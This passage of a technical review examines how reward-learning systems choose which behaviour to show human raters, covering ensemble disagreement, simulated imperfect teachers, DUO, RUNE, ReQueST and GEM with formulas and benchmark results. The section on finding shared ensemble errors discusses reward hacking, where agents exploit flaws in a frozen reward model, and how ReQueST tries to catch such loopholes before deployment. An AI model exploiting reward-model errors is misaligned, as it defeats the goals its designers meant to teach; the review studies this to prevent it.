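In the experiments described so far, the candidate pairs depended on what the agent had learned to do. If a selection rule helps the agent early on, later candidates also improve, which makes the rule's effect hard to measure. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* avoids this problem by using a fixed set of recorded behaviour. Its system selects pairs of segments from this set and trains both the reward model and the policy without acting in the environment.

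The researchers first checked whether the reward mattered by replacing it with zero or a constant and retraining the agents. On many standard datasets the agents did about as well as before, because this kind of training largely imitates the recorded behaviour. The reward did matter on five datasets: two mazes, a simulated two-legged runner called Halfcheetah, a traffic-merging problem and a kitchen robot. Better queries can make much difference only on tasks like these.

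The main comparison used synthetic labels and three runs per method. In the smaller maze, the system started with 5 random pairs and added one selected pair per round for five rounds. On Halfcheetah, it started with 50 pairs and added 10 per round for 15 rounds. Scores in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. The last two columns use the interquartile mean, which for three runs gives the middle run four times as much weight as each of the other two.

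| Dataset | Random, mean | Disagreement, mean | Information measure, mean | Random, interquartile mean | Disagreement, interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| Halfcheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 99.3 | 101.6 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | not given | not given |
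| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 75.2 | 138.5 |

Disagreement beat random selection on four of the five. Random selection scored best on traffic merging, as reported in the results section, although the paper's discussion claims that disagreement won on all five. The size of the gains also depends on how the runs are weighted. On the medium maze, the lead shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 when the middle run gets more weight, which suggests that one poor run pulled down the average for random selection. On Halfcheetah, the lead falls from 17.6 points to 2.3. The lead grows only on the kitchen robot.

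The results across all 16 datasets, including the 11 that failed the check, are more favourable to disagreement, which had a higher mean than random selection on 14. If selection had no effect and the datasets were independent, disagreement would lead on 14 or more about 0.2% of the time. The datasets aren't fully independent, since many use the same simulated robots, and four of the 14 leads are smaller than 1.5 points. The information measure beat random selection on only 10 of the 16. A pilot study with six people was consistent with the main result. Disagreement did best on the medium maze, scoring 122.6 compared with 134.6 for the true reward.

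Another test on Halfcheetah fits Clarke's explanation. Selecting by disagreement helped most when the system started with 50 labels, raising the score from 34.2 to 41.6, and helped less with 25 or 100. The researchers suggest that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without any selection.

### The variance of three predictions

Christiano and colleagues estimated uncertainty from only three networks. Suppose each network's prediction is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the system uses the variance of the draws to estimate the variance of that distribution. With $M$ networks, the typical error of the estimate, relative to the true value, is

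$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}}.$$

If the networks' predictions are independent and normally distributed, the standard error of their sample variance is 100% of the true variance for three networks, 71% for five and 58% for seven. If one pair of segments has twice the true variance of another, three networks rank the two pairs correctly 67% of the time, and seven networks 79%.

Picking the highest scores makes the problem worse. If every candidate had the same true variance, no query would be better than any other. With three networks, the top tenth would still have estimated variances more than 2.3 times the true value, and the system would be choosing at random without any sign that it was. These figures are only a rough guide, because real predictions are probabilities between 0 and 1 and don't follow a normal distribution.

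The offline experiments tested ensemble size directly, on recordings of a one-legged robot called Hopper. Selection by disagreement scored 1,024.5 with three networks, 1,116.1 with seven and 1,099.8 with fourteen. Part of the gain from three to seven may arise because that paper measures disagreement by the variance of the networks' choices, which can take only two values with three networks but four with seven. The information measure uses the predicted probabilities instead, and its score rose only slightly, from 1,088.8 with three networks to 1,092.2 with seven.

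Noisy estimates can't fully explain the weak gains. Clarke used five networks on the pole-balancing task and found no advantage over random selection, even though selecting with the same estimates reliably avoided duplicates. Larger ensembles also take longer to train, and training time was one of the two reasons Ibarz and colleagues gave for dropping the ensemble.

### Raters who make mistakes or disagree

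Most of these comparisons used synthetic labels, which contained no mistakes. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, built simulated teachers with human-like faults. Their teachers follow the Bradley-Terry rule with two added settings, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and prefer segment 1 with probability

$$P=\frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}},\qquad G_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r_t^i,$$

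where $r_t^i$ is the true reward of segment $i$ at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the segments. A very large $\beta$ gives a perfectly consistent teacher, and $\beta=0$ gives random answers. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the teacher pays more attention to the end of a clip. The short-sighted teacher uses $\gamma=0.9$, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for only 35% of its value.

The benchmark includes four teachers besides the perfect and short-sighted ones. One answers randomly according to the formula with $\beta=1$, one gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one skips pairs in which neither segment is good enough, and one calls close pairs a tie. Lee and colleagues tested two learning systems, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is a modern version of the 2017 method. PEBBLE first trains the agent to visit varied states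 without any reward, then reuses all of its past experience by relabelling it with the latest reward model.

Both systems learned fairly efficiently from correct answers but often performed poorly with teachers that could make mistakes. On Quadruped, a difficult four-legged robot task, teachers that skipped poor pairs or called close pairs a tie produced better results than a teacher that answered every query perfectly. A perfect teacher picks a winner even when the difference is trivial, which may cause the reward model to learn distinctions that don't matter.

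Lee and colleagues used disagreement to choose queries for both systems in this comparison, so the results show how whole systems respond to imperfect teachers, but not whether random selection would have worked better. They compared selection rules separately, but only on Quadruped, so that comparison can't show how the benefit of disagreement varies between tasks.

Imperfect answers probably hurt selection by disagreement in particular. Suppose raters have judged 20 nearly identical pairs, and 12 of them preferred the first behaviour. In bootstrap samples of these answers, the share preferring the first behaviour varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Two reward models that fit their samples closely could therefore predict 50% and 70%. The system would treat this gap as a sign of too little data and request another label, although another answer would be almost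 as unpredictable as a coin toss. With 200 answers the standard deviation falls to 3.5 points and the disagreement mostly disappears, but by then the system has used many labels on a question with no clear answer.

Uncertain pairs can also be hard for people to judge. Some systems choose pairs whose predicted preference is close to 50%, many of which are near ties. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *DUO* that this rule performed about as well as ensemble disagreement in earlier tests with a synthetic teacher, but argue that it would place a heavy burden on real people. A program compares two nearly equal rewards instantly and without error, so tests with a synthetic teacher can't measure that burden.

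Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random in their runs with human raters, who gave the wrong answer for between 5% and 10% of pairs. When they added errors at similar rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. A rule that favours difficult pairs would probably raise the error rate and lead people to declare more pairs incomparable.

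### Redundant and irrelevant queries

A selection rule can estimate uncertainty well and still choose a poor set of questions, because the top-scoring pairs in a batch often overlap. In Clarke's lava task, as in pole balancing, the information measure did worse when choosing ten pairs at once than when choosing them one at a time.

Choosing one pair at a time takes more computation. After each answer, Clarke's system retrained all its reward models from scratch and rescored the remaining candidates, although it waited until the end of the round to train the agent. Ibarz and colleagues complained about slow updates, and this procedure would make them much slower for large networks and thousands of labels.

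*DUO* uses a method that needs fewer resources. It describes each candidate pair by the difference in predicted reward between the two segments at each step. It then groups pairs with similar patterns and requests a preference only for the pair nearest the centre of each group. The number of groups depends on the data, so it makes fewer requests when the candidates are similar.

Feng and colleagues also address relevance. PEBBLE and similar systems draw candidates from everything the agent has ever done, including behaviour that it has long abandoned. The reward model may be very uncertain about a clumsy movement from early in training, but learning how bad it was won't help an agent that no longer moves that way. The policy improves by using rewards for the situations it visits now. *DUO* therefore scores each recorded run $\tau$ by how likely the current policy would be to take the same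 actions:

$$O(\tau)=\sum_t \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Runs that score below average are never used. Above the average, the chance of selection grows in proportion to the score, so a run two standard deviations above is twice as likely to be picked as a run one standard deviation above. This can keep an old run that still resembles current behaviour, which a simple preference for recent runs would miss.

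From these runs, the system forms pairs of segments and discards pairs when all its reward models prefer the same segment. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability. For predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8. Feng and colleagues argue that this gap suits a small ensemble better than the variance does, because estimating the variance accurately may take many networks.

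*DUO* was tested on three movement tasks and four robot-arm tasks, with five runs each and budgets from 200 to 10,000 queries. It learned faster or reached a higher score than five earlier methods on most tasks. On the door-opening task, all the methods reached similar final performance, but *DUO* used only about 2,760 queries while the others used almost their whole budget. The one method that did slightly better on Cheetah run, a running task, also favours current behaviour, by taking queries only from recent experience. Tests that removed one component at a time showed that relevance, uncertainty and diversity each contributed to the result.

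Some of the advantage came from timing, because *DUO* makes fewer queries per session and so spreads its budget over a longer part of training. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped, all of them improved, although *DUO* stayed ahead. In any comparison of selection rules, a rule that happens to delay its queries may look better at choosing them than it is.

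The main comparisons show that the complete *DUO* method beats other complete methods, but the methods differ in more than query selection. None of them is a version of *DUO* that picks its queries at random. The evidence from real people is also thin, because it comes from one person who already knew the task. That person answered 150 queries for *DUO* and 150 for PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a leg. The *DUO* agent succeeded in all ten evaluations, while the PEBBLE agent hardly stood up.

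### Rewarding the agent for disagreement

Query selection can only choose from behaviour that the agent has already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead used disagreement to change what the agent does. Their method, RUNE, pays the agent a bonus for reaching states where the reward models disagree:

$$r_t^{\text{total}}=\hat r_{\text{mean}}(s_t,a_t)+\beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}(s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

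Here $\hat r_{\text{mean}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{std}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward models' predictions, and $\beta_t$ is the weight of the bonus, unrelated to the $\beta$ of the simulated teachers. Liang and colleagues used three reward models and limited each prediction to between −1 and 1, which keeps the models on a common scale. If the three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.245. With the starting weight $\beta_0=0.05$, the bonus is 0.012. The weight then decays, halving about every 6,900 steps at a rate of $\rho=0.0001$, so the bonus acts mainly early in training.

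On robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels and five runs each, systems with RUNE reached final success rates at least as high as the same systems without it. RUNE raised success from 80% to 100% on Sweep Into with 10,000 queries, and from 66% to 80% on Door Unlock with 5,000. It also raised PrefPPO's success rate on Button Press from 46% to 64% with 20,000 queries. RUNE learned faster than three other exploration bonuses, including one based on disagreement among models that predict the next state. This suggests that uncertainty about the reward guides exploration better than unfamiliarity alone.

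The gains in final success were measured over few runs. On Sweep Into, the success rate without RUNE had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four successful runs and one complete failure would produce. In that case, a single run could account for the whole improvement. Liang and colleagues also tried three decay rates for the bonus and reported the best, but left PEBBLE at its original settings.

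PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement both with and without RUNE, so any gain from RUNE's exploration bonus is in addition to any gain from query selection. In later tests by Feng and colleagues, RUNE was one of five methods that DUO clearly outperformed on Quadruped. The bonus also requires the agent to try uncertain behaviour before anyone has judged it, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous for a physical robot.

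## ReQueST, 2019: synthesising queries before the agent is deployed

The earlier systems could ask people only about behaviour that had already occurred, during training or in a fixed set of recordings. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) removed this restriction in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), generates hypothetical behaviour using a dynamics model, which is a learned simulator of the environment, and asks the user to label it. An agent acts in the real environment only after the reward model has learned from many such labels. Jan Leike worked on this system as well as those from 2017 and 2018.

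ReQueST brought back the ensemble that the 2018 system had dropped. It used disagreement among the reward models as one of four rules for constructing queries, and removing that rule worsened results in two of the three test domains. However, a program supplied the labels in all three domains, and the test that showed the largest benefit was designed to need synthetic queries.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

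Suppose a robot moves along a line from 0 to 1, and a trap begins somewhere past the middle. Two reward models fit all the labels so far, but one places the edge of the trap at 0.6 and the other at 0.8. The best query is whether position 0.7 is safe, because the models make confident, opposite predictions there, and either answer would be strong evidence against one of them. A system that selects queries from past behaviour can select this one only if the robot has been to 0.7. If the robot always turned back at 0.5, drawing more candidates from its past behaviour wouldn't help. ReQueST adjusts the position to maximise the models' disagreement, which leads to 0.7.

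Synthesising queries before deployment also matters for safety. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of a mobile robot that might drive into a ditch. If people can judge only what the robot has done, it has to enter the ditch before anyone can label that as unsafe. With a simulator, the user can label a picture or description of the robot in the ditch instead.

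ReQueST therefore begins with a model of which trajectories are possible. A trajectory $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$ is a sequence of states and actions, and the model gives it the probability

$$p_\phi(\tau)=p_\phi(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p_\phi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The first factor describes which states behaviour can start from. The others come from the dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Both parts are trained on recordings made before any reward learning, such as random movements or safe expert demonstrations.

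No factor describes how likely an agent is to choose the actions, so driving straight off a road gets a high probability if the car would really move that way, even though no sensible driver would do it. *DUO* collects labels on what the agent does now, whereas ReQueST has no agent in the environment yet, so its queries have to cover what one might do later.

The optimiser needs a more compact representation of images than raw pixels, so the Car Racing experiments used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. An LSTM, a recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, predicted how the codes would change. A decoder then turned a synthesised sequence of codes back into video.

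### A classifier in place of a comparison

The user doesn't compare two clips, but labels every transition $(s,a,s')$ in a trajectory. In the control tasks the label is one of three categories: good, unsafe or neutral. Each reward model is a classifier that predicts the probability of each category, and the ensemble has four members. Their mean prediction is

$$\bar p(c\mid s,a,s')=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(c\mid s,a,s'),\qquad M=4.$$

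The planner needs a number, so each category $c$ has a fixed reward $R_c$, and the predicted reward is the average of these weighted by probability:

$$\hat r(s,a,s')=\sum_c \bar p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c.$$

If good is worth 1, unsafe −1 and neutral 0, a mean prediction of 0.7 good, 0.1 unsafe and 0.2 neutral gives a reward of 0.6.

Unlike the 2017 system, ReQueST doesn't have to normalise its reward models before averaging them, because the category values fix both the zero point and the scale. However, the user must be able to judge a single moment in absolute terms, which is easy for a car on grass but would be much harder for the quality of a backflip.

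### Disagreement as divergence from the mean

The 2017 system measured disagreement by the variance of predicted preferences. ReQueST follows Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who measured how far each member's distribution lies from the ensemble's mean distribution. Their measure is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added the divergences of all the members. ReQueST averages them, which ranks candidates in the same order:

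$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_c p_m(c)\,\log\frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}.$$

For a small example, take two members and list the categories as good, unsafe and neutral. The first member predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the second predicts (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so their mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The first member's divergence from the mean is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.45}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 0.460-0.150+0=0.31.$$

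By symmetry, the second member also diverges by 0.31, so $D$ is 0.31 nats, or about 0.45 bits.

This measure detects disagreement that the variance of predicted reward would miss. Suppose one member gives neutral a probability of 1 for a transition, while another gives good and unsafe a probability of 0.5 each. With values of 1 for good, −1 for unsafe and 0 for neutral, both predict a reward of 0, so the variance is 0. But their distributions don't overlap, so $D$ is 0.69 nats, the maximum for two members. A label would be very informative here, because the members disagree about whether the transition could be unsafe.

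The divergence is also the information measure from Clarke's experiments, written in another form. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_c p_m(c)\log p_m(c)-\sum_c\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(c)\Big)\log\bar p(c).$$

The first term is minus the average entropy of the members. In the second, the bracket is just $\bar p(c)$, so the term as a whole, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the mean. Therefore

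$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

In the example, the mean has an entropy of 0.949 nats and each member has an entropy of 0.639, so the difference is again 0.31. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) state the same identity. If the members stand for the possible reward functions, this difference estimates the mutual information between the label and the reward function, which is how much the label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which member is right.

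*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) had already based a query rule on mutual information. Reddy and colleagues cite it in a footnote and say they did not compare their measure with it. The identity shows that an ensemble version of that rule would have given the same scores for a single transition.

The two can differ for longer trajectories, because adding or averaging $D$ over the transitions counts overlapping information repeatedly. Suppose two transitions are so alike that, for both, each member makes the same prediction as in the example. The scores add up to 0.62 nats. If the two labels are independent once the correct member is known, they jointly provide only 0.46 nats of information, because some of the information in the second label is already in the first.

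### When unfamiliar states produce agreement

Like the variance in the 2017 system, $D$ is 0 when all the members are equally unsure, for example when all four give each category a probability of one third.

Xia and Bouganis found that this happens at scale. They trained five image classifiers on 200 categories from the ImageNet photograph collection and tested whether the measure could separate familiar images from images of other kinds. On photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, its false positive rate was 90% at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. The individual networks were often unsure about the unfamiliar images, which limited how much they could disagree. The measure did best on a dataset of images chosen because a network was confidently wrong about them.

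This is less damaging for building queries than for detecting unfamiliar images, because a detector has to give every unfamiliar image a high score, whereas ReQueST needs to find only some informative trajectories in each round. But it may never visit a region where all the members are equally unsure. The usual reason for subtracting the members' own entropy is to avoid questions with inherently unpredictable answers. That reason is weaker here because the synthetic labels come from a program that labels every transition correctly, so the entropy of the mean might have worked just as well. The subtraction is more useful with real people, whose answers vary.

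### Four kinds of query

ReQueST constructs trajectories using four acquisition functions rather than disagreement alone, and each function compensates for a weakness of the others. Leike and Reddy published clips of the trajectories each function produced in the Car Racing game after the reward model had been fully trained.

| What the query maximises | Purpose | Behaviour in Car Racing |
|---|---|---|
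| Disagreement among the reward models | Gather labels where the ensemble members contradict each other | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| Predicted reward | Find behaviour that the reward model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Minus the predicted reward | Gather examples of possibly unsafe states | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
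| Novelty | Cover a wide range of states whatever their predicted reward | The car stays still |

Only the disagreement queries need more than one reward model. The system could compute predicted reward with a single network, and novelty doesn't depend on the reward model's predictions.

The behaviour in the first row is what disagreement should produce in a trained model. The ensemble members agree about the middle of the road and about open grass, so the remaining uncertainty lies along the boundary. The novelty query in the last row shows a stationary car, which is unusual in driving data, but its label seems unlikely to add much to a reward model that already distinguishes road from grass.

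### Finding errors that every member shares

Reward-maximising queries can reveal errors that all members of an ensemble share. Suppose all four members were trained on examples in which driving on grey road was labelled good, and all four predict (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for a grey car park where driving is in fact unsafe. They agree exactly, so $D$ is 0 and searching for disagreement will not lead to the car park. But the predicted reward is high, at 0.85, so an optimiser that searches for high predicted reward can find the car park and show it to the user.

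When the user labels the car park transition unsafe, each member's loss on it is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3 nats, compared with 0.1 if the label had been good. Training on the label lowers the predicted reward for the car park and similar places. A label of good would have confirmed that the agent can be trusted to go to the car park, but the members would have learned little from it.

These queries work because the agent will later choose its actions by maximising the same predicted reward, so it might do whatever the optimiser finds. In the 2017 and 2018 systems, the agent itself found errors in the reward model during training, and new labels corrected them. ReQueST always deploys its agent with a finished reward model, like the frozen ones that agents exploited in the 2018 tests, so it has to find these errors in the simulator beforehand.

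Reddy and colleagues report that their method corrects reward hacking before deployment, but it can correct only errors that the simulator can represent and the optimiser can reach. Gradient-based search finds a nearby local optimum, so it may miss a loophole in a distant part of the state space. Queries that maximise or minimise predicted reward also miss errors where the predicted reward is middling. If all four ensemble members rate a dangerous shortcut as neutral, for example, only a novelty query might find it.

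Reward-minimising queries help catch states whose reward the ensemble underestimates, such as a safe state to which every ensemble member assigns a very low reward. An agent would avoid such a state and so never learn that it was harmless. These queries also supply unsafe examples, which are scarce in recordings made by careful demonstrators.

### Keeping the hypotheticals realistic

An optimiser that is free to choose any sequence of states can produce nonsense. The most contested image for four classifiers may be a blur that no camera would record, and a user's label for it says little about real driving. ReQueST therefore maximises a combination of the query's usefulness and its plausibility under the trajectory model:

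$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_\tau\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

$J$ is one of the four acquisition functions and $\lambda$ is the realism weight, which multiplies the log probability before it is added to $J$. For example, an unusual trajectory might have a disagreement score of 0.6 and a log probability of −12, and a more ordinary one a score of 0.4 and a log probability of −2. With $\lambda=0.01$ the totals are 0.48 and 0.38, so the unusual trajectory is chosen as the query. The choice switches to the ordinary one when $\lambda$ rises above 0.02, and at $\lambda=0.05$ the totals are 0 and 0.30.

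A low weight lets the system generate queries about rare states, which matters if the agent may later start somewhere unusual, while a high weight keeps the queries close to the recordings and makes them easier to judge. Leike and Reddy found that the best setting differed between domains, so it has to be tuned for each one. They could tune it by measuring performance with the true reward, but a designer working on a task without a known reward could not.

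The search itself relies on the fact that neural networks are differentiable. For any trial trajectory, the system can calculate how a small change in each state or action would alter the total, and it moves all of them in the direction that raises it. The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Train the trajectory model on existing recordings.
2. Build hypothetical trajectories by gradient-based search under each of the four acquisition functions.
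3. Ask the user to label every transition in them.
4. Add the labels to the dataset and retrain the reward models, then return to step 2 until the user is satisfied.
5. Deploy the agent.

ReQueST retrains its reward models between rounds, so each round of queries reflects the answers to the last. Models that disagreed about a region may agree after retraining, and the optimiser then searches elsewhere. The 2017 system also retrained its reward models as labels arrived, but its next set of candidates depended on how its agent had responded to the new reward, whereas in ReQueST retraining the reward models is enough to change the queries.

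### Deployment on the ensemble's mean

The deployed agent uses model-predictive control instead of a separately trained policy. Each time it plans, it simulates possible action sequences with the dynamics model and looks for the one with the highest total predicted reward. It carries out the beginning of that sequence, observes the result and plans again. This lets the agent foresee that a turn leads into a trap and avoid it without having been there.

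The predicted reward comes from the mean of the four members' predictions, and their disagreement is no longer used. In the earlier example, the two members with opposing predictions had a mean of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). If good is worth 1 and unsafe −1, the predicted reward is 0, so the planner would treat this transition the same as one known to be neutral. If unsafe were worth −10, the predicted reward would be about −4, and the planner would avoid it. Any caution at deployment comes from the values that the designers give to the categories. The ensemble contributes to safety earlier, by directing queries to cases where its members disagree.

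### Three test domains

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that learned only from behaviour in the training environment. One used random behaviour, and the other used behaviour that maximised the current predicted reward, as in earlier systems. According to the *ReQueST* code page, a synthetic oracle provided the labels in all the experiments. They ran each method with three random seeds.

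The simplest domain is MNIST, which involves classifying handwritten digits. There is no sequence of actions, so each query is a single synthesised image and the label is the digit it shows. This tests how well queries are constructed, without the difficulty of planning. ReQueST learned a better classifier than the baselines from the same number of labels.

In the second domain, navigation, a point agent moves around a two-dimensional square that contains a goal region and a trap. During training, the agent starts at the lower left corner, (0, 0), close to the goal. In the test, it starts at the upper right corner, (1, 1), and has to go around the nearby trap to reach the goal. Agents that learn by acting in the training environment find the goal immediately and have no reason to explore the far corner, so their reward models never receive a label for the trap.

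In the published learning curves, ReQueST's crash rate in the test environment fell from about 0.9 to nearly 0 as labels accumulated, and its success rate fluctuated between about 0.6 and 0.8. In the remaining episodes, between a fifth and two fifths of the total, the agent avoided the trap but didn't reach the goal. The baselines never succeeded. Reddy and colleagues give the baselines' failure rate as 75%, which evidently counts crashes, since the curves put their crash rate between 0.7 and 0.9. Maps of the learned reward explain the result. ReQueST reproduced the boundaries of both the trap and the goal, while the baseline missed the trap completely and extended the goal region too far.

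The last domain is Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees images and must drive over as many patches of road as possible while keeping off the grass. ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700, compared with less than 1,000 for both baselines. This was the more demanding test because ReQueST had to synthesise image sequences with a learned dynamics model, and errors in that model could have made the queries useless.

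Leike and Reddy describe ReQueST as the first reward-modelling method, to their knowledge, to learn safely about unsafe states and to scale to neural networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. The results support asking about hypothetical behaviour. They provide less evidence about the value of disagreement, because the baselines used only real behaviour and also lacked ReQueST's mixture of four query types. A system that selected real navigation data by disagreement would probably have failed as well, since no candidate would have shown the trap.

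### Removing one kind of query

Reddy and colleagues got more direct evidence from an ablation, in which they removed individual acquisition functions and measured performance again. ReQueST did worse on MNIST and navigation without the disagreement queries. In Car Racing, removing the reward-minimising queries reduced performance the most.

Removing the queries that maximise disagreement hurts performance on MNIST because classifying digits well depends on the boundaries between ten classes, and the images on which the ensemble members disagree lie near those boundaries. Navigation is similar, since the reward model has to learn the outline of two regions. A query deep inside the goal or far from both regions adds very little information once the model has a few labels from each of those areas.

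Car Racing has a visually simpler boundary to learn, because grass is green and road is grey. A plausible reason for its dependence on reward-minimising queries is that the reward model needs clear examples of the car on grass, and driving straight off the road is the quickest way to get them. Disagreement queries stop near the edge, where each transition shows both surfaces.

Leike and Reddy add that the usefulness of each kind of query depends on how much data the system has collected. This fits the earlier finding from control tasks that an ensemble needs some labels before its disagreement becomes informative. It also means that dividing labels between the four kinds of query in fixed proportions is unlikely to be ideal throughout training.

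The ablation tests whether disagreement adds anything to three other purposeful rules, while the 2017 and later work compared it with random selection. The ablation is a harder test in one respect, since novelty queries already provide broad coverage. But each ReQueST variant constructed its queries by optimisation, so the result doesn't show that disagreement would be equally valuable for choosing among candidates that the agent happened to produce. With three seeds, moderate differences between variants could also be due to chance, but the gap in navigation between a success rate of 0 and one above 0.6 is very unlikely to be.

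### How far the results reach

Reddy and colleagues deliberately introduced a shift between training and test in the navigation task, which favours a method that can query any part of the square. When they removed the shift, ReQueST had no advantage over the baselines. Behaviour from the training environment then covers the states the reward model will face at deployment, so synthetic queries add nothing important. Whether the method is worth the added complexity depends on how much the deployed agent's situations will differ from those in training, which designers may not know in advance.

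Navigation also provides no evidence about errors in a learned simulator, because its dynamics were hard-coded. Its queries were only one transition long, so trajectory optimisation meant only choosing a point in the square and a movement from it. A two-dimensional square is easy to search exhaustively, and even a regular grid of queries would have found the trap. Of the three domains, only Car Racing combines learned dynamics with sequences of actions.

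A larger limitation is that the users were simulated. A real person would have to watch reconstructed images, decide whether a blurred car was on the road, and label each moment. As in the control tasks, the queries with the most ensemble disagreement may be the hardest to judge, since they tend to show borderline cases such as a car halfway onto the verge. The realism weight helps only with implausible images, and borderline cases can be realistic.

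The claim to learn about unsafe states without visiting them also needs qualifying, because it applies only to the reward-learning phase, which happens entirely in the simulator. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, who later built a three-dimensional version with human contractors, point out in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) that the recordings used to train the original simulator came from random exploration, which might itself be unsafe. Random movement in a racing game does no harm, but a real car could not gather its data this way. Recordings by a careful driver would be safer to collect, though a simulator trained only on them might not depict a crash accurately enough for anyone to label it.

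*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) criticises mutual information as a query rule because it ignores which inputs the model will have to handle, so it may favour data of little relevance. This criticism applies more strongly to synthesising queries than to selecting them from a pool of past behaviour, because the pool at least contains things an agent did, whereas an optimiser can search anywhere for states on which the reward models disagree. ReQueST's realism term favours states that are possible, but an agent may never meet them. Its reward-maximising queries make up for some of this because they concentrate on what a planner would choose.

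### A reimplementation that failed to generalise

*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) used ReQueST as a baseline on a different problem. Its agent watches one demonstration of someone arranging objects in a two-dimensional physics simulation and has to achieve the same goal from a new starting arrangement. The demonstration is ambiguous because if a triangle ends up between a circle and a square, for example, the goal might concern all three objects or only the distance between two of them. To find out, the agent proposes other arrangements, which the user accepts or rejects.

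The reimplemented ReQueST had four reward models and two categories, good and neutral. It used the true physics simulation instead of a learned dynamics model, and its reward models trained on the demonstration before the first query. On all eight tasks with simulated feedback, it still failed to learn a reward that worked in the test environment. Errors in the dynamics can't explain this failure, since the simulation was exact. On a ninth task, three human participants each answered 30 queries for ReQueST and 30 for the new method, GEM, and GEM did significantly better.

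GEM had advantages largely unrelated to how it chose queries. It represents the goal as a graph whose edges are relationships between pairs of objects, and it tests whether an edge can be removed or whether a relationship stays the same when the objects rotate. Each accepted answer lets it generate many equivalent arrangements as extra training data. ReQueST used the same graph-based network but did not search for a simpler graph or generate such data. It also trained for far fewer steps. Over 30 queries, ReQueST made about 75 updates (ten for every four queries), compared with 150,000 for GEM (5,000 per query).

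The changes to ReQueST may have weakened it further. Each query was a single state sampled relative to the previous one, starting from the end of the demonstration, so the system could no longer jump to any informative arrangement as it could in the original navigation task. GEM with randomly generated queries also failed on all eight tasks, so the simulated results don't show whether ReQueST's queries were better or worse than random ones.

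GEM's own query rule is nevertheless a form of disagreement. After proposing a new graph, it trains a new reward function and looks for a state that this function rates highly and the old one does not:

$$s_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_s\;\big[R_{\text{new}}(s)-0.2\,R_{\text{old}}(s)\big].$$

When Netanyahu and colleagues removed the second term, so that queries no longer had to distinguish the two reward functions, GEM succeeded on some but not all of the eight tasks. The two functions differ because each encodes a specific hypothesis about the goal, such as whether the square matters. Four networks that differ mainly in their random starting weights may all learn from the same demonstration that the square belongs beside the circle. None of them would then lead to a query that moves the square away to test whether the user objects.

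## Reward learning with learned dynamics models after ReQueST

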